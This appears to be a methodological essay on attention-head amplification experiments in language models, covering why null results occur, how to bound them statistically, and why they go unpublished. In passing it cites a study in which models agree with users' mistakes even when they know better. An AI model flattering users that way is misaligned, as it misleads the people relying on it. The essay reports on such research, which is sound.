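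Replacing the early head's weights with the ones it has at the end of training worked much better. In the 160M model, this transplant raised the logit difference to +0.849 and accuracy to 68.7%. It also made the logit difference positive in the 410M and 1B models. It closed 35.3% of the gap to the fully trained model at 160M, 67.9% at 410M and 40.5% at 1B, whereas transplanting eight other heads together never closed more than 10.7%.

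The amplification result is weak evidence for Dahiya and Blondin's conclusion that the early head is not a weaker version of the mature one, though they may well be right. At α = 16, the head's direct effect on John's logit grows from −0.034 to about −0.54, but the model starts 0.753 behind. By this rough estimate, the answer would flip only above α = 23, and matching the mature head's −6.22 would take a multiplier of about 183. Even if the early head were identical to the mature one except for an output 183 times smaller, it would have only 9% of the mature head's strength at α = 16 and would still fail the test.

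The sum is only a guide, because it includes John's logit but not Mary's and leaves out the final normalisation and the response of later layers. The measured gain at α = 16 was 0.218, less than half the predicted 0.51. In the 410M model it was 0.112, more than the predicted 0.075. Even a multiplier of 183 might not be enough. When Dahiya and Blondin inserted the mature head's output into the early 160M model, the logit difference rose by only 0.583, which would leave it at about −0.17. The figure of −6.22 is for the mature model, and the early model's later layers and unembedding may convert the same vector into logits differently.

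Tracing the head through training gives better evidence for their conclusion. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, its attention to the second "John" fell from 2.1% to 0.9%, while its small effect on John's logit doubled, so that effect probably didn't yet come mainly from reading the second "John", as it does in the mature head. By step 3,000, attention had jumped to 85%, but the direct effect was only −1.34, about a fifth of its final size. The head apparently had to learn both where to attend and what to write. Forcing the early head to attend to the second "John" would test these separately, but Dahiya and Blondin don't report doing so.

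They also write that amplification doesn't improve the early model's behaviour. That claim is slightly too strong, because every increase in α raised the logit difference, and the accuracy figures imply a probability of sufficiency (PS) of at least 0.07 at α = 16. They report no control heads or confidence intervals for this test, so another head might have produced the same small gain.

The experiment refutes the claim that multiplying L8H9's output by up to 16 makes the model prefer the correct name on average at this checkpoint. The transplant shows that the rest of the early model can respond to a useful signal from this head and that the measure can detect the response, so the problem was probably the early head's own output.

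### Silent heads and heads with the wrong information

A researcher can check for a nearly silent head before running the test. Multiplying the head's output by α should produce a change of about α − 1 times the head's direct effect, before any response from later layers. If this change is far smaller than the shortfall at every multiplier in the planned range, a null result is expected whether or not the head has the proposed function.

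Removing a head gives another estimate of its effect, one that includes indirect effects. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, Dahiya and Blondin found the heads that suppress the repeated name at the end of training, then replaced each head's output with its average at step 1,500. The logit difference changed by about 0.002. If the response is roughly linear, multiplying a head's output by 16 would change the logit difference by about 0.03, but it started 1.5 to 1.7 below zero. A null result from amplification would therefore add almost nothing to what removal had already shown.

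A head can also have a large output that contains nothing useful for the answer. The output's norm helps distinguish this case from a head that is doing little of anything, which has a small output. If the output is large but barely changes the relevant logits, directly or through later layers, the head is probably carrying other information. Patching in its output from a prompt where the behaviour is strong can then show whether the head can carry the right information. If the patch works at normal strength but amplification fails at α = 8, the researcher should reject the claim about the head's current output, but not the claim that the head can transmit the signal.

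### Missing partners

In an AND circuit, amplifying one head does nothing while its partner is off. To detect this, a researcher can amplify head A alone, supply head B's signal alone by patching, and then do both:

interaction = gain from both − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

Suppose amplifying A raises the logit difference by 0.1, supplying B raises it by 0.2, and doing both raises it by 1.5. The interaction is 1.2, so most of the effect requires both heads. A test of A alone would probably have looked like a null result.

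Dahiya and Blondin used the same kind of calculation to test their suspicion that the early model might detect that "John" appears twice and give the name an extra boost. If so, having the name in both positions should raise its logit by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The interaction in Pythia 160M was −1.052, so the combined effect was smaller than that sum, which counts against their explanation.

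The effects of partner heads can also add up. In Pythia 410M, transplanting the mature suppressing head closed 67.9% of the gap. Also transplanting eight heads that raise the correct name's logit brought the total to 88.1%. A suppressing head can lower John's logit without raising Mary's, so a measure that requires the model to output "Mary" could miss much of what the head does.

### Later components that offset the change

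Researchers discovered self-repair by removing components and finding that the damage was smaller than they expected. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, recorded the change in the correct next token's logit, and compared this with the change in the head's direct effect:

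self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, in models from Pythia 160M to Llama 7B. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

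They studied removal, not amplification, and only some of the mechanisms should apply to both. Erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes, probably does. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Removing the early component therefore lowers the logit by only 0.3x. If the later component keeps responding in proportion, multiplying the early component's output by 4 raises the net contribution from 0.3x to 1.2x. This is a gain of 0.9x, whereas the direct effect alone would add 3x.

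Normalisation should also hide part of an amplification effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation factor alone offsets around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average. Backup heads should not hide an amplification effect, because amplifying a head that is already working does not trigger them to take over.

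One of Rushing and Nanda's experiments comes closer to amplification. They took the output of head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by 1, 3 or 5, and added the result to the stream the head reads. The head's new direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added. If a later head responds this way to an earlier head's signal, its contribution will shrink as the earlier head's grows, and the total may hardly change.

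*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a simpler account of self-repair, in which the later component always opposes the earlier one and removing the earlier one only lifts this opposition. Tests in four instruction-tuned models and on the Mary task in GPT-2 small support a linear relationship between the strength of the earlier signal and the later component's contribution, within the range of naturally occurring activations. A multiplier of 5 may go outside that range, and the relationship may not hold there.

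A researcher can check whether later components offset the effect of amplifying a head by comparing the full effect with the direct effect. If the logit difference rises by 2.0 when the later components are held fixed but by only 0.3 when they run normally, they are offsetting most of the change. The claim that amplification produces the behaviour in the ordinary model is still false on those prompts, but the head does write a signal that favours the behaviour.

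### Opposing heads

Heads that work against the behaviour can hide an effect even if they don't respond to the amplified head. At step 2,000 in Pythia 160M, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 heads whose outputs favoured John. Replacing those outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804, slightly more than the model's usual shortfall of 0.753. A suppressing head that added 0.5 to the logit difference would therefore leave John ahead on many prompts, so its effect would be visible in that measure but not in most of the answers.

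Replacing the opposing heads' outputs with averages and then repeating the amplification can show whether the head was outweighed. If the gain in logit difference is about the same as before but many more answers flip, the head was probably outweighed. If the gain is larger than before, the opposing heads were also responding to the amplified head.

Opposing heads often respond to an intervention. In GPT-2 small, for example, amplifying a head that copies words should increase suppression by the copy-suppressing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia 410M were removed one at a time, copy suppression fell almost to zero and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce the backup heads' response, so seeing no change after blocking one direct path doesn't rule out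 an offset.

### No room to increase

Accuracy can't rise much if it is already close to 100%, and it may stay at zero even if the model is improving. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on two tasks that show these problems. The model repeated a sequence of four words correctly in 99.5% of 200 examples, so at most one more example could improve. On simple addition it got none of 200 right. The correct answers had an average log-probability of −7.44, or a probability of about 0.06%. An intervention could make such an answer ten times as probable and still leave accuracy at zero.

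Log-probability avoids both limits. Huang removed heads one at a time, and removing one of the five heads chosen on half of the copying examples lowered the correct word's log-probability on the other half by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for heads in random sets. The same measure also works for amplification.

*Copying Before Suppression* has a similar floor effect. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M's most probable next word is neither Mary nor John on 98.67% of prompts. If Dahiya and Blondin had counted how often the model produced "Mary", the successful transplant might have looked like a failure.

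*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of models that go along with users' mistakes, reports a ceiling effect. Qwen3-8B already agreed every time, so no intervention could increase the rate. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a zeroing intervention shifted the logit margin toward agreement by 0.33, but the model already agreed 93 to 95% of the time, so the rate had little room to rise.

The head itself may also already have its full effect at its usual level of attention. If so, accuracy should stay level when a researcher forces the head's attention above that level and drop when they force it below. The heads in EuroLLM 1.7B that made no significant difference at any level of attention don't fit this pattern. As Maka and colleagues conclude, the model probably doesn't depend on them for the choices in the test.

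### Code that scales the wrong quantity

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64 numbers. The model concatenates these outputs and multiplies them by the output matrix, which mixes all 12 heads into every entry of the result. A programmer who wants to change the third head might mistakenly take the third block of 64 numbers after this multiplication instead of before it, and would then change part of every head's contribution.

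Huang found this mistake in existing ablation code. On the copying task, the effects it measured for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the effects of the correct ablation (r = 0.057). The two versions shared none of their top five heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. Amplification code can contain the same mistake, and would then produce null results for heads that work and positive results for heads that don't.

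The faulty code still leaves the model unchanged when the multiplier α is 1, so testing that case won't catch the error. A better check is to calculate the head's output h_i separately, using its slice of the output matrix, and confirm that the intervention changes the layer's output by exactly (α − 1) · h_i. Huang's tests check that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers before they are multiplied by the output matrix.

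### Chosen heads that do no better than random ones

Matched controls can turn a disappointing result into evidence against a claim. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a puzzle where the model has to combine six numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step, goes back when it abandons an attempt, and reaches a correct final answer about 71% of the time.

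Simple classifiers could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the written search (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Nwadike and colleagues then looked for directions in the activations that would make the model reason better. They took one set from the classifiers, took another from the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect solutions, and trained a third directly to raise the probability of a correct answer. They added these directions to the outputs of chosen heads while the model worked on new problems. This is steering, so it doesn't show what amplification would do.

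None of the directions helped consistently. These are some of the results for attention heads, each on 256 problems:

| Source of the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct training | 5 | 3 |
| Classifiers, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Nwadike and colleagues also compared randomly chosen heads with heads selected for how well they separated correct from incorrect solutions. On 512 problems, the selected heads had no consistent advantage. Reversing the sign of the added direction made no consistent difference either. If the direction controlled correctness, adding it should help and subtracting it should hurt. The results better fit a signal that accompanies correct reasoning without causing it.

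Some of the rival explanations don't apply. The model failed on more than a quarter of the problems, so there was room to improve. The interventions changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so they had some effect. But Nwadike and colleagues had no case in which steering was known to improve reasoning, so they couldn't show that their test would detect an improvement of a given size. Their detailed comparison of steering strengths also used only 16 problems per setting. A strength that corrected 5% of problems would have corrected none of the 16 about 44% of the time, so they could easily have missed a useful setting.

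### How to put a bound on a null result

A non-significant result may mean only that the test was too weak. A positive control helps to rule this out. The researcher can amplify a head that is known to affect the same behaviour, or add a vector of known size that favours the right answer. If the test can't detect a deliberate change of 0.5 in the logit difference, it can't rule out that the head being tested has an effect of that size. The control should also resemble the real test. Quirke's controls for moving arithmetic operations between prompts didn't resemble it closely enough.

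A researcher who claims that an effect is negligible has to define how small an effect must be to count as negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter (the margin) before seeing the data, and justifying the choice. The standard equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains.

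Suppose amplifying a head changes the mean logit difference by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.1. The 90% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21. The researcher can call the effect negligible if the margin is 0.3, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is 0.2. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 here.

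The effect of a successful intervention is a natural guide to the margin below which an effect counts as negligible. The transplant in Pythia 160M raised the logit difference by 1.602. If Dahiya and Blondin had set the margin at a tenth of that, or 0.16, they could not have called the gain of 0.218 at α = 16 negligible, even though the model still preferred the wrong name.

Another of their experiments shows why the interval matters as well as the estimate. When a name appears twice, heads that copy names divide their attention between the two mentions. To test whether the model had learned to divide it in a way that reduces copying, Dahiya and Blondin compared the actual division with an equal split. All seven differences were smaller than their bound of 0.02. But once they allowed for prompts that shared a sentence template, all seven 95% intervals extended beyond that bound, so they rightly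 do not claim equivalence.

If a researcher didn't choose a margin in advance, the data can still bound the size of the effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does something similar and calls the results exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are too small to matter. If the bound is very wide, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. Both approaches seem better than reporting only that a test was not significant.

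When the outcome is whether an answer flips, zero successes don't mean a zero rate. After n independent prompts without a flip, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n):

| Prompts with no flips | Highest true rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1.0% |

These figures assume independent prompts, but a hundred prompts built from five templates provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this problem in one of its null results. The analysis used 195 test items and had a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations, but the items came from only 75 prompts. If all the items from a prompt behaved identically, the minimum would be about 0.54. The paper rules out only effects larger than its design could detect.

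The ChainSearch results bound the net gain in accuracy much more tightly than the probability of sufficiency (PS). With the directions that Nwadike and colleagues trained directly, 5 wrong answers became right and 3 right answers became wrong, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points (95% interval about −1.4 to 2.9). This is good evidence against a gain of 5 points in that setting. If the model normally fails on 29% of the 256 problems, or about 74, correcting 5 gives a PS of 0.07, but the true value could be as high as 0.15.

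A larger sample can also weaken an apparent effect. With 200 examples per task, Huang found that removing the five selected heads hurt copying more than arithmetic by 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single run with 500 examples, where the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Removing the heads hurt copying in both runs, but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying was weaker in the second.

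### Result patterns and verdicts

These verdicts apply only to the head, behaviour, prompts and multipliers in the test.

| Result of the amplification test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The behaviour rises with α and matched controls stay flat | Supports sufficiency in the inducing sense |
| The behaviour rises equally for chosen and control heads | No evidence for the chosen head; general disturbance is likely |
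| The behaviour falls as α rises and controls stay flat | Refutes the claim; strengthening the head works against the behaviour |
| No change, the interval is within a preset margin, and a comparable positive control works | Refutes the claim that the head has an effect of meaningful size |
| No change, but the interval extends beyond the margin | Inconclusive; use more independent prompts |
| No change, and the positive control also fails | Uninformative; check the code, the measure and the prompts |
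| No change, and the head's normal output is tiny | Refutes only amplification in this range; force its attention or patch in an output |
| Amplification fails, but patching or a transplant works | The head can carry the signal, but its present output does not carry enough of it |
| The effect is large with later components held fixed and small otherwise | Later components offset the head; it is insufficient in the ordinary model |
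| The head works only when another head's signal is supplied | Sufficient only with that partner active |
| The logit difference rises but few answers flip | A real but limited effect; report its size and the probability of sufficiency (PS) |
| Accuracy stays near 0% or 100% | Inconclusive until a continuous measure confirms it |

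## Why null results are rarely published

Researchers often report that amplifying a head produced the expected behaviour, but seldom report that it didn't. This may be because they are good at choosing heads or because they leave out their failures. Finding out which would require a count of every test they ran, including the ones they never wrote up. There seems to be no such count for head amplification, or for mechanistic interpretability in general, so the evidence has to come from other fields and from a few projects in which researchers recorded everything they tried.

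### Evidence from other fields

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal wrote about the "file drawer", where researchers leave studies that found nothing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reviews later attempts to measure how many studies end up there. In 2014 Franco and colleagues looked at experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers had never written up roughly two thirds of the null results, so those results never reached a journal editor.

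Psychology offers a more direct comparison through Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, compared with 96% of 152 standard papers. Researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for hypotheses they doubted, so Lee is too generous in calling this a controlled test. But this selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

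McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to outperform standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse. *Reproducibility* (2025) suggests that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and they attract few citations.

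Reuss (2025), in *The state of null results*, describes a Springer Nature survey of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. Of those surveyed, 98% recognised the value of null results, but only 53% said they had ever produced one. The 53% figure seems low, since nearly all active researchers must have had a hypothesis fail. Some may not think of a failed test as a result. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* also reports a stark mismatch between how much researchers value other people's null results and how they treat their own.

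The nearest thing to a count of null results in interpretability comes from Kendiukhov (2026), *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* Kendiukhov had an AI system propose and test 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The system recorded every outcome. Of the 111 hypotheses that Kendiukhov could assign to a single subject, about 27 gave positive results, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 positive results survived the strictest controls.

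These hypotheses concerned the geometry of the models' internal vectors, not attention heads, and a system that can test ideas with little effort may try weaker ones than a person would. The proportions may therefore be quite different for head amplification. Even in this project, the negative results are less prominent than the positive ones. The paper's table of its strongest findings lists 11 positives and 3 negatives, and the rest are in an online repository.

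### Why failed amplifications are easy to drop

An amplification test succeeds if any one multiplier produces the behaviour, so a researcher who tries 2, 4, 8 and 16 and sees it at 8 has something to report. If none of them produces it, the head may be irrelevant, or something else, such as an inactive partner component or a coding mistake, may have hidden its effect. The researcher has little to report until they have ruled out most of the other explanations.

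Ruling out other explanations for a null result is usually more work than the first experiment, which takes a line of code and one run for each prompt and multiplier. Dahiya and Blondin traced their null result in Pythia to the early head itself by transplanting the same head's weights from the end of training. They could do this only because each Pythia model comes with 154 saved checkpoints, far more than most developers release.

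Nwadike and colleagues, who tried to steer a model toward correct reasoning in the ChainSearch puzzle, compared steered and unsteered answers 68,096 times under 236 conditions. This was practical because their model was tiny. They note that the same kind of work can become prohibitively expensive with a few billion parameters. Testing so many conditions also makes it easy to present a null result as a positive one. If steering had no effect, up to about six of the 236 conditions could still show a statistically significant improvement by chance, and a less careful team could have published only those.

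Researchers often amplify a head because ablation has already suggested that it matters. They can publish the ablation result on its own, since the claim that the head is necessary doesn't depend on amplification. If amplification has no effect, they can leave that test out without weakening the paper, and readers won't know they ran it.

Dahiya and Blondin reported their failed amplification in an appendix. It tested whether the early model's failure is just a weaker version of the mature circuit, and they conclude in the main text that it isn't. But when they refer readers to the appendix for additional controls, they mention two other experiments and not this one. Nwadike and colleagues state their overall negative result in the abstract, but their comparison of steering strengths, the closest they come to a dose-response curve, is also in an appendix. Both results are public, but someone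 searching titles and abstracts for failed amplifications would miss Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia result.

### What the missing results do to the literature

Suppose researchers test 100 claims that a head is sufficient for some behaviour, and 20 of the claims are true. The tests have 60% power, which means they detect 60% of real effects, and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Positive result | Null result |
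|---|---|---|
| 20 true claims | 12 | 8 |
| 80 false claims | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 16 | 84 |

If researchers publish only positive results, readers see 16 results, 4 of which are wrong. They don't see the 84 null results, 8 of which are wrong. So a quarter of the published results are wrong, compared with about a tenth of the unpublished ones.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In this example the gap is 16/16 − 12/16, or 0.25. If researchers published all 100 results, 16% of the hypotheses would be presented as successful and 20% would be true, so the gap would fall to −0.04.

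Nobody knows the real numbers for head amplification. The share of published positives that are false depends heavily on how well researchers choose which heads to test. If 50 of the 100 claims were true, that share would be only about 8%.

The example also assumes one test per claim. A researcher who tries five multipliers and reports the best has up to a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of finding an effect that isn't there. At that rate, about 18 of the 80 false claims would look true. Even if the search also found all 20 true claims, nearly half of the 38 published positives would be false. The real rate should be lower, because five multipliers applied to the same head on the same prompts share much of their error. The 23% figure is a better fit for five research groups testing the same false claim independently. If one group gets a positive result and publishes it, the other four groups' null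 results go unpublished.

### Are editors right to decline null results?

Many null results deserve to stay unpublished. Most heads have little to do with most behaviours, so a paper showing that a particular head doesn't produce a particular behaviour would surprise nobody. Lee wants more failures published, but distinguishes sound experiments that found nothing from flawed experiments and from cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Lee warns that publishing many careless reports of failure could be worse than publishing as few as we do now.

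NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, now lets authors submit to its main track under the heading "Negative Results". Its reviewing guidelines require more than an experiment that didn't turn out as the authors hoped. The paper has to analyse the failure in depth, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict something that many of them believe.

A short calculation supports this caution in some cases but not in others. The table shows how likely a claim is to be true before and after a test with a false-positive rate of 5%:

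| Probability before the test | Power | After a positive | After a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% | 1% |
| 70% | 60% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | 11% |

When a claim is doubtful and the test is weak, a positive result raises the claim's probability by 55 percentage points and a null lowers it by only 10. An editor with limited space would reasonably prefer the positive result. But if ablation and other evidence have already made the claim 70% likely, and the test is sensitive, a positive result raises the probability by 28 points and a null lowers it by 59. Researchers can most easily drop failed amplifications that follow a successful ablation, so the results most likely to go unpublished may be the most informative.

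The value of a null result depends on the test being sensitive. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats sensitivity as a requirement for negative results in any science. Quirke made this a rule for experiments that injected directions into a model's residual stream. A success rate of zero counted as a negative result only if the test passed preregistered validity checks. If the test failed them, the result counted neither for nor against the claim. An editor could apply the same rule to amplification experiments by publishing null results whose positive controls worked and declining the rest.

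### Three negative results that did appear

Some negative results on model internals have been made public despite these obstacles. The first of the following three studies scaled attention heads down, but none of the three amplified them.

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to give small language models habits such as admitting uncertainty and checking their own work. An early internal draft reported that training had raised a model's score on a programming test from 14.6% to 29.9%, but the test had cut off every answer at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. Sadasivan withheld the draft and tried other methods.

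Sadasivan tested "head tempering", which multiplies the outputs of selected heads by a factor below 1, and chose the heads by comparing their activity on correct and incorrect answers. In Gemma 4 E2B, damping the heads linked to expressing uncertainty left that behavior unchanged and lowered the content score by 7 points. Damping the heads linked to self-checking moved that behavior in the wrong direction. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, one run looked promising, but a second run with a different random seed gave worse results than no damping.

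Sadasivan reports no clean success in five variants. Only four of them tested an intervention, because the fifth searched the heads' outputs for a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers and didn't find one. The four interventions are evidence against the idea that weakening these heads improves the habits without damaging content, but they provide little evidence about what amplifying the heads would do. A researcher who had stopped after the first seed could have published the Qwen result as a positive.

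Kendiukhov had earlier run 153 preregistered statistical tests on scGPT and Geneformer. Other researchers had suggested that attention in these models reveals which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov found that adding attention to simple properties of individual genes did not improve predictions of how cells respond to changes in gene activity. Removing the heads that best matched known regulation also harmed the models' performance least.

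That last finding comes from ablation, so to rule out heads that do almost nothing, Kendiukhov checked how much removing each head changed the model's internal states or outputs, and treated a null as informative only if the change was substantial. The overall result was negative, but for 7 of 18 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), attention did carry a reliable signal about their targets.

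The last study is a failed replication. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, added vectors for particular concepts to the internal state of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 immediately detected the injection, named the concept and stayed coherent on about 20% of trials. An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt. None of the 400 trials met all of Lindsey's criteria, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

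The researcher ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If the true success rate were 20%, all 20 trials would fail only about 1% of the time, but if it were 5%, they would all fail 36% of the time. So the experiment is good evidence against a rate like Claude's at the settings it covered, but weaker evidence against a small effect at one of them.

The injections did affect Llama's output. At high strengths the concept appeared in the output, but the text was nonsensical, and at low strengths the text was coherent but didn't mention the concept. The study has no positive control, such as a model on which the same code succeeds. The researcher also used a compressed version of Llama to save money and couldn't rule out that compression caused the failure. One failed replication is far too little evidence for the researcher's tentative conclusion that the ability comes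 from Anthropic's particular training.

### Where researchers can publish null results

Researchers have more places to send negative results than they did a few years ago, but the rules suit some kinds much better than others. NeurIPS requires a negative result to contradict a popular belief, which would often be hard to show for a null result from a new amplification test. A team that misjudges whether its result qualifies can't switch the paper to another category, including the general one, after submitting it.

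Failed replications are easier to publish. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes negative results and partial failures to reproduce as being as valuable as confirmations. The NeurIPS list of topics also includes studies that examine a set of related papers, which could eventually supply the missing count for interpretability. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability in 2026. These tracks suit work like the 2025 replications of the factual-recall experiments, but they help less when a researcher's first test of a newly identified head fails, because there is no published claim to reproduce.

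Two workshops specialise in negative results. One is the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, whose seventh edition, in October 2026, accepted papers of up to four pages. Suitable contributions include ablation studies showing that a component's contribution differs from what earlier work reported. The organisers also invited researchers with accepted papers to nominate the original positive work for a joint discussion.

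The workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better, held at the ICLR conference in April 2026, asked for four things: a problem, a solution from earlier literature, the negative outcome, and an investigation of why the solution failed. For a null result from an amplification experiment, that investigation can take the most work. The workshop also accepted two-page papers without all four elements, which probably best suit a simple, well-controlled failure. Full papers could have four pages and unlimited appendices, although reviewers didn't have to consider the appendices.

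The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has become broader. Its *Reminder* (2025) invited rigorous replications and critiques as well as standard experiments. Its *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage because the workshop is non-archival, meaning it doesn't formally publish its papers. Dahiya and Blondin presented earlier work on the same project at the workshop. Authors can still submit non-archival work elsewhere, but it may be harder to trace for anyone who later tries to count null results.

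Online forums have the lowest barrier to publication. The introspection replication appeared in a forum post with its code, and a post about the single-cell stress test summarised a longer paper. Readers can respond within hours, but nobody has to check the work before it is posted.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a platform, between a forum and a journal, where researchers could post and revise critiques, replications and negative results at any time. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Such a platform could help resolve these cases, provided researchers had a reason to spend time on it.

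### Preregistration and complete reporting

In a preregistered study, researchers record their predictions and analysis before they see the results. *Phase Space Attention* (2026), which tests a modified form of attention, registered four predictions. One was that a property of the modification would correlate with accuracy at above 0.8, but the correlation was 0.507. The paper reports this prediction as failed, even though the correlation was highly significant and would have been higher if the analysis had also accounted for problem length. Without the registered threshold, the same result could easily have been presented as a success.

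Preregistration is harder to enforce for language models than for clinical trials. Anyone can download GPT-2 and amplify a head in a few minutes, so a researcher could run the test privately, register the prediction that worked, and run it again. Researchers also can't sensibly register everything at the start, because they need to explore a little to choose a head and a range of multipliers. Preregistration is probably most useful for the final test. After choosing the head and the multipliers on one set of prompts, the researcher would register a prediction for a new set, along with the positive control and the smallest effect that would matter.

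A registered test can still go unpublished. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) proposed that conferences review the hypothesis and experimental design first, then publish the paper whatever the results, much as journals do with Registered Reports. It noted that this wouldn't suit every paper, mainly because good reviewers are scarce. That shortage has worsened as submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, according to Lee. Waiting months for approval also makes little sense for an experiment that takes an afternoon, though it might for a large study of many heads and models.

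Reporting every multiplier takes much less work, because the researcher already has the numbers. A full curve also makes it hard to present one lucky multiplier as typical. Dahiya and Blondin listed the results for all four multipliers they tried in Pythia 160M, and Zhang and colleagues published their sweep up to and including the collapse.

It doesn't reveal the heads, prompts or measures that a researcher tried and abandoned. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested that publishers could require authors to include all the negative results that led to a positive one, and index them so that search engines can find them. Under their 2026 rules, the venues above invite negative results but don't require authors to include those that led to a positive one. ICPC, a software-engineering conference, invites researchers whose method succeeded to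 write up the earlier failed attempts in its track for replications and negative results.

For attention heads, a narrower requirement would probably help more. Authors who use ablation to argue that a head causes a behaviour could also report whether they tried amplifying the head, with which multipliers, and what happened. This would take a few lines and get the null results that are easiest to omit into print. If they had no positive control, they could say so and call the result inconclusive.
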